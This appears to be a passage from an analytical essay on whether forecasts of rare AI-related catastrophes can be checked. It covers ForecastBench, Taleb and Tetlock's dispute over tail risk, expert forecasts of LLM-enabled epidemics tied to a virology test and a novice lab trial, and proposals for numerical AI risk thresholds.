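Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with underestimation, which they say scoring easily reveals, because a forecast of zero gets an infinite log-score penalty if the event happens. But there is no such penalty until the event happens. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, considers a world with a 2% chance of a catastrophe such as a pandemic. If that is the chance each year, the first catastrophe will take 50 years on average, and until then anyone who says zero will outscore anyone who correctly says 2%. There is a 60% chance that 25 years will pass without a catastrophe, which is long enough for someone to build a reputation on forecasts of zero.

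Narayanan and Kapoor also think the scoring rules encourage high estimates, because a forecaster who is unsure of the right probability gets the best expected score by reporting the mean of the plausible values. They think the median might better match what we mean by a "true belief". If someone is 90% sure that a risk is one in a million and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 10%, the median is one in a million and the mean is about 1%. But the expected number of deaths depends on the mean, so reporting the mean doesn't exaggerate the risk.

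### Whether ForecastBench could supply the questions

Computers can easily handle a few hundred or a few thousand questions. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that automatically produces 1,000 questions every two weeks to test AI forecasters. Half are single questions and half ask about pairs of events. Some come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Others are made by applying templates to public data, and ask, for example, whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. Every AI system must answer every question, so differences in their scores can't come from answering different sets of questions.

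At that rate, ForecastBench produces about 26,000 questions a year. Few of them may be about rare events now, but the templates could easily cover a tenfold rise in protests instead of a 10% rise, in every country and every month. This could provide hundreds of questions with probabilities around 1%.

They wouldn't all be independent, though. The original question bank held 5,948 single questions, which can form millions of pairs, but as few as 25 questions can form 300 pairs. ForecastBench also asks about the same data series at up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead, and one war or recession can affect many series. Suppose 1,000 questions fall into 20 groups of 50, with a correlation of 0.1 between outcomes within each group. They would tell us about as much about how often the events happen as 170 independent questions. That is too few to refute a probability of 1%, although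 a year of new questions could be enough.

Until a market question resolves, ForecastBench scores each forecast against the crowd's latest forecast on the site. A system that copies the crowd will therefore look accurate even when the crowd overestimates the chance of an unlikely event. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 forecasters on ForecastBench and, after allowing for the number of tests, found none that clearly did better than the market price it had received.

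AI forecasters make such a large test practical. The human superforecasters in the original study answered 200 questions, while an AI system can answer thousands. AI systems have also caught up quickly in accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically level with them by July 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with a snapshot of superforecasters' answers from 2024. But a live contest gave a similar result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points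 per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier the lead had been 20 points.

Simulated worlds could provide independent repetitions. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock proposed in 2022 that forecasters use them to practice judging probabilities below 1%. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is now using Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which computer players build rival empires. Researchers could replay one saved position 30,000 times and count how often a rare disaster follows. They could also change one thing and measure its effect.

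With enough computing power, researchers could find out whether an AI forecaster's 1% forecasts are right in Freeciv, and probably whether they are right for protests and prices. This wouldn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about the election forecaster and the aliens. Skill doesn't always carry over even between subjects with plenty of data, as the superforecasters' record on AI progress shows. Forecasts on questions closer to AI catastrophe, such as whether an AI system will cause a hundred deaths next year, would be better evidence. But there are few such questions, and their answers mostly depend on the same few companies and models.

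Karger and colleagues suggest looking for early-warning signs that correlate strongly with the long-term risk but weakly with one another. Such signs would help with both problems, but nobody can measure their correlation with a catastrophe that has never happened, so it has to be estimated by judgment.

### Taleb and Tetlock on the size of the loss

The risk analyst Nassim Nicholas Taleb has a different objection to track records. He thinks someone can be very good at predicting whether a loss will exceed some limit and know nothing about how large it will be. Taleb and Tetlock (2013), in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, warn that yes-or-no predictions poorly capture most real exposures, which have no fixed size. The two later disagreed about what followed from this. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*,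 called superforecasting a "masquerade" when people use it to assess extreme risks.

Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that a loss exceeds *x*. *The Probability Conflation* (Taleb, Richman and colleagues, 2023) gives the expected loss from events larger than some limit *K* as *K* × *P*(*K*), plus the sum of *P*(*x*) over all larger values of *x*. A forecaster who answers "will the loss exceed *K*?" provides only the first term. The second can be much larger for fat-tailed losses, where a few extreme cases account for most of the total.

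Suppose an epidemic has a 1% chance of killing more than a million people, and above a million *P*(*x*) is proportional to *x* to the power −*α*. The table shows the expected deaths from tolls above a million, capping the toll at the world population of 8 billion.

| Tail exponent *α* | Probability of exceeding two million deaths | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.13% | 15,000 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 100,000 |
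| 0.5 | 0.71% | 1.8 million |

The 1% forecast is correct in every row, but the expected death toll varies more than a hundredfold. A risk threshold that limits only the chance of "more than a million deaths" would treat these three risks as equal. Taleb and colleagues put the exponent for pandemics well below 1.

Forecasters could also answer questions about larger death tolls. At 100 million deaths, the probability is one in 100 million in the first row and 0.1% in the last. These answers would show how dangerous the tail is, but they are much harder to check. Taleb's objection is weaker for human extinction, because everyone would die, so the number of deaths isn't in doubt.

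Tetlock and colleagues replied in 2022 that they had never claimed to measure extreme risks. They wanted to help intelligence analysts with questions that would soon have answers. They conceded that their methods should help less with rarer events, and slow feedback is one plausible reason. Someone who forecasts 100 independent events a year, each with a 0.1% chance, will wait about ten years on average to see one happen.

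Their illustration suggests a further limit on how much skill helps a cautious decision-maker, since someone determined to miss almost no threats would get many false alarms from superforecasters and ordinary forecasters alike. Using rough figures from tournaments, they estimate that to catch 84% of real threats, superforecasters would raise an alarm on 50% of the harmless cases and ordinary forecasters on 67%. To catch 99%, the figures are 90% and 96%.

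But Tetlock and colleagues argue that Taleb's approach also needs probabilities. Taleb and his coauthors favor precaution under uncertainty, and compare it to leaving a plane if you doubt the pilot's skill. They accept that some claims of risk are frivolous, and limit their advice to threats that multiply and could affect whole systems, as a contagious disease does. Tetlock and colleagues ask how anyone can identify the frivolous claims without judging how likely they are. Without such judgments, anyone with a frightening story could block genetically modified crops or a particle accelerator. This objection seems right, because leaving the plane is easy only when another will come along. A passenger on the last flight out of a war zone would have to weigh how bad the pilot might be.

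In their 2023 reply, Taleb and colleagues denied that the two approaches complement each other. They asked whether raising the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would change any practical decision. Tetlock and colleagues had asked what a prudent US president would have done in late 2019 if the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 had risen from 1% to 10%. The examples are compatible, because going from 15% to 17% raises the expected loss by about an eighth, while going from 1% to 10% multiplies it by ten. The second change would matter more, but tournaments have tested changes of that kind least.

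Taleb prefers extreme value theory, which uses the largest events on record to estimate how fat a distribution's tail is. That works for floods and perhaps for pandemics. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, so his method has no more data than Tetlock's.

### Forecasts that pass yes-or-no tests

A recent experiment supports Taleb and colleagues on the difference between probability and size, although it comes from the institute that runs ForecastBench. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) had about 28 language models forecast quantities in Freeciv, such as the size of an empire's treasury. For each quantity, the models gave a low value that they thought the outcome had a 10% chance of falling below and a high value that they thought it had a 10% chance of exceeding. Merrill and colleagues scored these ranges with a measure that in effect averages the Brier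 score over every possible cutoff. They also scored the models on ordinary yes-or-no questions.

At the longest horizon, more capable models did better on the yes-or-no questions (a correlation of +0.45 between capability and accuracy) but worse on the ranges (−0.42). The errors were at the upper end of the ranges, because the more capable models recognized rapid growth and extended it, so their high estimates were far too high when a war or another shock ended the growth. In simulated epidemics, the correlation was −0.62 when growth was exponential until an intervention stopped it, and +0.61 when growth was linear.

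The same thing happened with real data, including 1,339 measles seasons in US states between 1928 and 1962. In one forecast of Brazilian inflation in the 1980s, a model's output mentioned that a currency reform might stabilize prices, but its middle estimate followed the trend and was about seven million times too high. Telling the models what the numbers represented reversed the effect for COVID-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation.

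So a model could rank near the top of a yes-or-no benchmark while badly exaggerating how large an epidemic might become. ForecastBench's organizers planned to add questions about ranges in fall 2026. These would help, but the highest value that Merrill and colleagues asked models to estimate was one with a 10% chance of being exceeded, so their results don't show how the models would judge a 1% or 0.1% chance.

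### Whether unreliable numbers are still useful

Molly Hickman, who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends the use of probabilities in a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. Hickman agrees that estimates of extinction vary widely, but thinks the alternatives are worse. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "negligible", and readers can't tell whether that means 1% or one in a billion. Numbers also let readers track how opinion changes. In the months before Russia invaded Ukraine, some news reports suggested an invasion was coming and others suggested it wasn't. On Metaculus, the estimated chance of an invasion before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, less than two weeks before it happened.

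The Ukraine forecast is a single success with a mid-range probability, so it doesn't show that anyone can accurately estimate a risk of 0.1%. Hickman's argument about consistency is more relevant to small risks. Suppose one person puts the chance of AI extinction at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. Hickman imagines that an AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, moves to one in a thousand. The second, who had given it an 80% chance, moves only to 10.2%. The size of each change shows how likely that person had thought the attack was.

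The first person's numbers can't all be right, however. A 1% chance of an attack, followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction, already gives one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate for all causes. This mistake helps Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if the person had only said "very unlikely". Checking whether estimates are consistent can therefore reveal errors without a track record, although consistent estimates can still be inaccurate.

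Hickman also thinks the exact probability of extinction matters less to policymakers than which events might lead to it and how much risk they would accept. This view is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's than it appears, because they want policies that are compatible with a range of estimates, and they support forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects. Hickman asks which range of estimates they mean.

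A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raises a related objection. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. The reader asks how they can be confident of this if nobody can estimate that risk. The reader also asks whether a good policy, if it should help even when the risk is negligible, should also help when the risk is high.

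In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor give a partial answer by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. Advocates of restrictions must then justify their high estimates, while opponents don't have to prove that the risk is low. This is a reasonable principle for a government to adopt, and it could justify rejecting a burdensome ban when the evidence is weak. But it doesn't make a low estimate more accurate, and the claim that restrictions would increase the risk still needs its own evidence. The principle also has little bearing on measures that restrict nobody, such as funding safety research.

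Another reader points out that policymakers need to know how much a policy would change the risk, and they can't learn that from a single probability of extinction. Someone might put the chance of extinction from an asteroid near zero because people would deflect it, but that wouldn't be a good reason to cancel the deflection program. Most estimates of AI risk similarly include unstated guesses about what companies and governments will do. A forecaster can avoid this problem by giving two probabilities, one with a particular safeguard and one without it.

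## Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics tied to a capability test

The Forecasting Research Institute collected paired forecasts of this kind for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025). It asked 68 people how likely a large human-caused epidemic would be in 2028, and how their answer would change if large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots, did well on certain tests, or if governments and companies adopted certain safeguards. It could take centuries to check a forecast of such an epidemic, but testers can find out within weeks whether a model has reached a given score.

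### The panel and its forecasts

The panel of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters answered between December 2024 and February 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 59% of the experts had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Some of the experts were faculty at leading laboratories, and others worked at biosecurity think tanks or had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity. People who attend such workshops may be more worried about the subject than other biologists.

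The event was a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. These are the experts' median forecasts of its probability in 2028:

| Condition | Median expert forecast |
|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on orders for synthetic DNA and RNA | 0.4% |

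The safeguards in the last row would make it harder to trick AI models into giving dangerous help and would legally require sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. The experts thought these measures would remove most of the added risk.

The increase in annual probability from 0.3% to 1.5% is 1.2 percentage points. Multiplied by 100,000 deaths, that is at least 1,200 additional expected deaths a year. By the same arithmetic, the safeguards would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year.

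The real figures are probably much higher, because an epidemic that kills 100,000 people could go on to kill millions. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) modeled only epidemics that individuals or very small groups start deliberately. Righetti estimated that if AI crossed two capability thresholds, the annual probability would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. This implies roughly 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. If the epidemics in the institute's study were as deadly on average, the 1.2-percentage-point increase would add about 17,000 expected deaths a year.

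Individual forecasts varied widely around the medians. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a later survey in which the institute asked 77 people a nearly identical question. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the respondents said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more. The lower figure implies at least five expected deaths a year, and the higher one at least 1,000. Righetti's 90% ranges are also wide, from 0.02% to 1.4% without the new AI capabilities and from 0.15% to 13% with them.

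### AI passed the test years early

The Virology Capabilities Test, in the second row of the table, measures how well a person or an AI system can troubleshoot laboratory problems. The nonprofit SecureBio built it with partners. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience, and 322 remained after review and testing. Virologists then answered questions matched to their specialties, to set a demanding comparison for the AI systems.

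Most of the institute's panel expected AI to match the top team only after 2030. In April 2025, about two months after the survey ended, the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8%, while the virologists averaged 22.1%, and that it outscored 94% of them on questions in their own specialties. The institute thinks AI had probably also reached a second capability from the survey, strong performance on long written questions about biological risk.

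The forecasters were partly wrong about what AI systems could already do. SecureBio reports that AI systems began to outscore individual virologists in February 2024, almost a year before the survey. Matching the best of five teams is a harder standard, but someone who knew of the earlier results would be unlikely to have expected AI to take until the 2030s to meet it.

A conditional forecast can still be useful when the expected date is wrong. Suppose a government tolerates an annual epidemic risk of up to 1%. The median expert put the risk at 1.5% if AI matches the top team and there are no safeguards, so the government should require safeguards once AI reaches that level. That rule would have taken effect in April 2025, regardless of what anyone had predicted about 2030. The condition was also specific enough to leave little room for argument about whether AI had met it.

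But a government that expected to have until 2030 might have had no safeguards ready. Panjabi (2026) argues in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* that voluntary measures are not enough and that governments need clear triggers for action before a crisis. The timing of the o3 result supports having governments prepare the response when they choose the trigger, since a DNA screening law could easily take longer to write and pass than the warning allows.

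### A high test score and success in the laboratory

A system that answers questions well may not help a beginner do the work. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research and found it to be at an early stage and often speculative. It argues that determining whether AI increases the risk requires both a sound account of how harm would occur and a robust way to test that account. A troubleshooting test covers one part of such an account. It doesn't measure whether a beginner can follow the advice, or whether anyone who could follow it wants to cause an epidemic.

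A randomized trial has since tested the first of these gaps. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and several LLMs from the summer of 2025, some of which had their biosecurity safeguards removed. Parry and colleagues report that 5.2% of the LLM group completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

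AI had passed the virology test by the time of the trial, but it gave novices no detectable help with these tasks. This is a good reason to doubt that the test score alone justifies a fivefold increase in risk. It is weaker evidence that AI gives no help at all, because only five people succeeded in one group and four in the other. The trial also doesn't show how much AI helps trained biologists, or what models released since then can do.

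### From several forecasts to a trigger

A government could work out where to set a trigger if it had forecasts for several levels of capability rather than for only two conditions. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes splitting a risk into its component factors and linking each factor to a measure of AI capability. Experts estimate each factor's value at several capability levels, with confidence intervals, and researchers fill in the values between them. The paper recommends relying on expert judgment, as the nuclear power industry does, because the connection between test results and harm is too complex to calculate directly.

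Parry and colleagues give three points on a simpler curve of this type. They asked forecasters to imagine that Active Site repeated its trial in 2026 with newer models. The median forecast probability of a large human-caused outbreak was 0.3% if 5% of the novices with LLMs succeeded, 0.7% if 25% succeeded, and 1.3% if 50% succeeded.

If straight lines connect these points, a government with a 1% limit would act once about 38% of novices with LLMs succeeded. If all three forecasts are three times too low, the risk is already 0.9% when 5% succeed and reaches 1% when about 7% do. If they are three times too high, the risk stays below 1% even when half of the novices succeed. A threefold error in the forecasts could therefore move the trigger to just above the 2025 result or remove it altogether.

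The trigger would be more stable if the government limited risk to twice its starting level. The curve doubles, from 0.3% to 0.6%, when about 20% of novices succeed. The trigger would stay at 20% even if every forecast were wrong by the same factor.

People can accept the institute's estimate of a 0.3% chance of an epidemic in a year without accepting that the chance rises fivefold if AI passes the test, or the reverse. Applying a limit on relative risk requires only the fivefold figure, but applying a limit on deaths requires both. At the later survey's lower quartile of 0.005%, a fivefold increase adds at least 20 expected deaths a year. At its upper quartile of 1%, the same increase adds at least 4,000. Koessler and colleagues prefer absolute limits for this reason.

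### How little history can say about the level

Past epidemics provide only a rough check on the experts' median of 0.3%. Researchers still disagree about whether COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident, which would count as human-caused under the definition in the institute's later survey. If it did, the rate since 1945 would be above 1% a year, several times the experts' median. If it didn't, there may be no clear case in that period, which would make the observed rate zero. But even if the true rate were 1% a year, there would be about a 45% chance of seeing no cases in 80 years.

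Outcomes in future years will test these forecasts only slowly. An annual risk of 0.3% would become hard to believe only after about 1,000 years without an epidemic. A 2028 without an epidemic would barely favor the baseline forecast over the conditional one, because the baseline forecast implied a 99.7% chance of that outcome and the conditional forecast implied 98.5%.

To rely less on data from rare attacks, Righetti combined case studies, comparisons with other fields and expert judgment. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave somewhat lower estimates of 0.1% a year without the new capabilities and 0.6% with them. Their rough agreement with Righetti gives some reassurance about the model's arithmetic, but they had read the report, so their estimates don't independently confirm it. Righetti also notes that experts using similar models have reached vastly different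 conclusions about nuclear terrorism and laboratory accidents.

### Whether people judge ratios better than levels

Ratios should be easier to forecast than absolute risks because they can require estimating fewer factors. Suppose the risk is the number of attempts, multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds, multiplied by the chance that a success grows into an epidemic. If AI changes only the chance that an attempt succeeds, the other two factors cancel in the ratio of the risk with AI to the risk without it. A forecaster who doesn't know how often people make such attempts can then still estimate how much AI would raise the risk. This advantage shrinks if AI also changes the number of attempts, for example by encouraging people who would otherwise have thought the task hopeless.

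However, forecasters don't consistently agree more about ratios than about absolute risks. In the 2022 tournament's follow-up survey, the experts' extinction estimate was about nine times the superforecasters', but assuming that AGI would arrive by 2070 multiplied the two estimates by similar factors, about three and four. In the epidemic study, the baselines were close, at 0.38% for superforecasters and 0.3% for experts. But if AI matched the top virologists, superforecasters expected the risk to rise less than twofold, to 0.7%, while experts expected a fivefold rise. The headline ratio is the experts', and using the superforecasters' figures would cut the minimum number of added deaths from 1,200 a year to 320.

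Agreement wouldn't prove accuracy anyway, but the Active Site trial allows a rare direct check because the institute asked people to predict each group's success rate before they saw the results. The table shows the median predictions, and the ratio is the rate with LLMs divided by the rate without them.

| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
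| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

All respondents together overestimated the internet-only rate by a factor of 1.8 and the ratio by a factor of nearly three. The virologists had by far the worst estimates of the success rates but the best estimate of the ratio. The superforecasters came close on the internet-only rate but expected LLMs to double it.

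The trial had too few successes to show which group judged the ratio best. A rough 95% confidence interval for the true ratio runs from 0.2 to 2.8, which includes all three predictions. The predictions for the group with LLMs were clearly too high, since 27% would have meant about 21 successes instead of four. The trial doesn't support the idea that people judge ratios better in general, but one trial of novices can't rule it out.

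A larger trial could measure how much AI improves a person's skill. This would let researchers check part of the ratio between the risk of an epidemic with an AI system and the risk without it, without waiting for an epidemic. They can't measure the whole ratio directly, because they can't observe the same period both with and without the system. They would still have to judge how a change in skill affects the chance of an epidemic. The forecasters expected the effect to be less than proportional, since a fivefold difference in novices' success raised their median outbreak forecast only from 0.3% to 0.7%.

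### Whether the question raises the answer

Researchers who ask how a test result would change a forecast may imply that it should. A forecaster who has just written 0.3% might feel that repeating it would look careless. Some answers in the epidemic study are consistent with this. The experts gave 1.5% if AI did well on a troubleshooting test and 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a virus, although the second seems much closer to actual harm. The institute also reports similar increases for some of the other capabilities among the 13 it asked about.

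Forecasters may reasonably have treated every condition as a sign of the same general progress, since an AI system that can do one of these things can probably do several. The conditions also supposed that AI would reach these scores in the first quarter of 2026, years before most of the panel expected it. Progress that much faster than expected would be a reason to worry about more than virology. If forecasters reasoned this way, the 1.5% isn't an estimate of the effect of this one ability, and preventing AI from learning virology might not bring the risk back to 0.3%.

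The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, also found an increase of about fivefold, but with a different kind of condition, the speed of AI progress. Experts' median estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2050 was 1% if AI progressed slowly and 5% if it progressed rapidly. For 2100, the estimates were 2% and 10%. For 2030, they were 0.08% and 1%, a twelvefold difference. If forecasters were just multiplying by a habitual amount, the increase would probably not be so much larger for the nearest date.

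AI forecasters gave a smaller increase in risk for a smaller change in capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute began publishing automated forecasts by AI models in September 2026. The estimated chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 when each model's forecast assumed that AI capabilities six months later would be at the 75th percentile of its own expectations. This suggests that conditional forecasts can respond to the size of the change, though it doesn't show that 1.42 is right.

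Researchers could measure how much the question itself affects forecasts by randomly assigning forecasters different conditions, including some that should hardly matter, such as an AI scoring high on an art history test. If the art history condition also doubled the forecast of an epidemic, most of a twofold increase for a virology test would be suspect.

### Forecasts after AI passed the test

If a condition comes true and nothing else changes, a consistent forecaster should adopt their conditional forecast. The panel's median baseline was 0.3% because most members thought AI was unlikely to match the top virologists by early 2026. Someone who gave 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI matched the virologists must have put the chance of that happening by then at 20% at most, since 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Once AI matched them, that person should have moved to about 1.5%.

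The median forecast in the institute's later survey, conducted after AI had passed the test, was still 0.3%. The panels differed somewhat, as superforecasters, who had expected a smaller increase, made up a slightly larger share of the second. AI companies had also begun to add safeguards, which the first panel had expected to remove most of the added risk. Even so, since the median did not rise, the 1.5% may not reflect what experts believe now.

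Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again after learning the results of the Active Site trial. Their median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their forecasts, nine raised them and 30 made no change. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The range of the middle half of forecasts also narrowed, but respondents had seen one another's answers as well as the results, so some may have moved toward the group.

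The forecasters expected slow progress, predicting that 7% of novices with LLMs would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The first panel also expected slow progress on the virology test and was wrong within months. If these forecasters have also underestimated progress, their own conditional answers imply a risk much higher than 0.2%. Their median estimate was 1.3% if half of the novices succeed.

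Based on the first panel's forecasts, a government with a 1% risk limit would have needed new safeguards as soon as AI passed the test, but not based on the later forecasts. A government with a 0.1% limit would have needed to act under either set of forecasts, even without the fivefold increase. Governments can use a test result to decide when to ask for new forecasts, but whether they should also impose safeguards automatically depends on how much risk they will accept.

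## Numerical risk thresholds: the AI proposals and the record in engineering

Before a government can let a test result trigger safeguards automatically, it has to decide how much risk it will accept. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear reactors have set numerical limits on risk for decades. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues proposed doing the same for AI. By then, three companies had published capability thresholds, but companies didn't appear to have decided what probability of harm they would accept.

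### The case for a limit on risk

Koessler and colleagues propose that, until risk estimates improve, companies decide mainly by capability thresholds, set with the help of a risk threshold. Companies in most other industries compare each new risk estimate directly with the limit. Koessler and colleagues would keep that comparison as a second check, in case a capability threshold is badly placed or out of date. A model that failed the check might need a regulator's permission or further testing, but failing wouldn't automatically block its release.

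One reason to start from risk is that an alarming capability may do little harm. A model might give good instructions for an attack that hardly anyone wants to attempt, or that defenders can easily stop. Another reason is that a company that chooses its thresholds for hacking and biology separately could accept a hundred times as many expected deaths from one as from the other without noticing. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates alone would reveal the discrepancy. But if the company also sets a limit before anyone has estimated a new model's risk, managers can't look at the estimate afterward and declare it acceptable.

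A company that can't change the risk limit has an incentive to lower its risk estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies divide the work among several groups of assessors. For a biological attack, for example, one group could estimate how much AI helps with planning and another how much it helps with acquiring the weapon. This would make it harder to deliberately manipulate the result, but small biases would still compound. If five groups each give a figure that is a quarter too low, multiplying their figures gives less than a quarter of the correct value.

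Someone also has to choose the threshold, and most regulators seem to have copied theirs from other industries or countries. Many limit the risk to any one person to a one-in-a-million chance of death per year. But for accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits that Koessler and colleagues cite range from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, so there is no single engineering standard to copy.

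Some of these rules, when extended to the scale of an AI catastrophe, also give limits so low that nobody could tell whether an AI model's added risk stayed below them. The Dutch nuclear regulator limits the probability of an accident that kills ten people to 1 in 100,000 per year, and divides that limit by 100 each time the death toll rises tenfold. Extending the rule to 100,000 deaths, far beyond its intended use, would give a limit of one in ten trillion per year. The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute put the existing chance of a human-caused epidemic of that size at 0.3% a year, about 30 billion times higher.

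The right number also depends on what it covers. US regulators once set separate limits for rocket launches of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast, then replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million. For AI, a harder question is whether to measure added risk against a world without AI or a world with competitors' models. If five companies each add 0.2 percentage points of risk, they all stay within a limit of 0.2 but together add 1 point. And if each company assumes that its rivals will release a similar model anyway, each can claim to add almost no risk.

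Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked 166 experts about such ideas in autumn 2024, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The experts agreed that risk thresholds should inform release decisions (1.22) and that reliable ways of estimating the risk are lacking (1.23). They gave weaker support to using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds (0.56), which is the main use that Koessler and colleagues recommend. Respondents from private companies were neutral on a similar statement (−0.08), while everyone else tended to agree (0.70). The average was exactly zero on whether a strict rule should bar the release of any model that exceeds a risk threshold. Schuett also co-wrote the 2024 proposal. The survey didn't ask whether thresholds are a good idea, so it is better evidence about which kinds of threshold experts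 prefer than about whether they want any.

### From a risk limit to a capability trigger

Suppose officials expect two attempts a year at a certain kind of attack, each with a 0.1% chance of success without AI. The chance of a successful attack is then about 0.2% a year. The officials will let an AI model add at most 0.2 percentage points to it. If the model multiplies each attempt's chance of success by *U*, the yearly chance becomes 0.2% × *U*, and the model has added 0.2% × (*U* − 1). It reaches the limit when *U* is 2, so the trigger is a twofold uplift. In general, the trigger is

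1 + (permitted rise) / (attempts per year × chance of success per attempt).

Testers then need a measurement that corresponds to twofold uplift, such as a trial in which twice as many people complete a task with the model as without it.

Suppose the 0.1% could be wrong by a factor of three either way. The trigger should then be 1.3-fold if the true chance is 0.3%, or fourfold if it is 0.033%. This table shows how many percentage points a model at each trigger would add to the yearly risk.

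| Trigger | True chance 0.033% | True chance 0.1% | True chance 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.2 |
| Twofold | 0.07 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Fourfold | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

Cautious officials would choose 1.3-fold, the only trigger that keeps the added risk within 0.2 points in every column. They would then restrict models that add only a third of the permitted risk if the original estimate was right, or a ninth if the true chance is 0.033%. Biologists with legitimate uses for those models would have to wait or do without them.

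A low trigger is also harder to test for. In Active Site's laboratory trial, about 7% of novices succeeded using only the internet. At that baseline rate, a trial would need about 50 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fourfold uplift, about 320 for a twofold uplift, and about 2,300 for a 1.3-fold uplift. Officials who choose a low trigger may therefore have to rely on a cheaper, less direct measure, such as a written test, or act on any sign of uplift.

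Officials could compromise by limiting the average added risk instead of the worst case. If the three possible chances of success are equally likely, their mean is 0.144%, and the trigger is 1.7-fold. This is below twofold because the high value raises the mean more than the low value reduces it. If 0.3% turned out to be right, the added risk would still be twice the limit, so this choice suits officials who care more about the expected number of attacks than about never exceeding the limit.

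The number of attempts matters just as much. If it is also uncertain by a factor of three, the trigger could be anywhere from 1.1-fold to tenfold. If the model led people to try who otherwise would not have, and attempts doubled from two to four, that increase would use up the whole allowance even if each attempt were no more likely to succeed.

Estimating risk at this early stage gives the company more time to examine the estimate, with no particular product waiting for release. But Koessler and colleagues would let a company keep a capability threshold that looks too lax given its own risk estimates, if the capability is very beneficial or the company has good reason to distrust the estimates. This exception is sensible when the estimates are poor, but it weakens the commitment that was one of the main reasons for having a limit.

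### Risk models since 2024

Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, have tried to replace such invented numbers with real estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* calculates the harm from an attack scenario by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Experts estimate a range for each factor, and a computer draws thousands of values from those ranges and multiplies them. The result might be 90% confidence that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year if a model scores above a certain level. A regulator could then compare that damage with a limit.

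*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated AI's effects on one of them, a ransomware attack on smaller companies. Language models playing five different experts estimated the effects on all nine. In seven of the nine scenarios, access to the best AI available in autumn 2025 increased the expected losses.

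The human experts disagreed much more about the numbers of attackers and attempts and the damage per attack than about the chances of success. One expert, asked how much AI would raise a factor, gave a figure that was a third of the starting value without AI. The language models' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of their other estimates were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences, and in some cases the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the language models'. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

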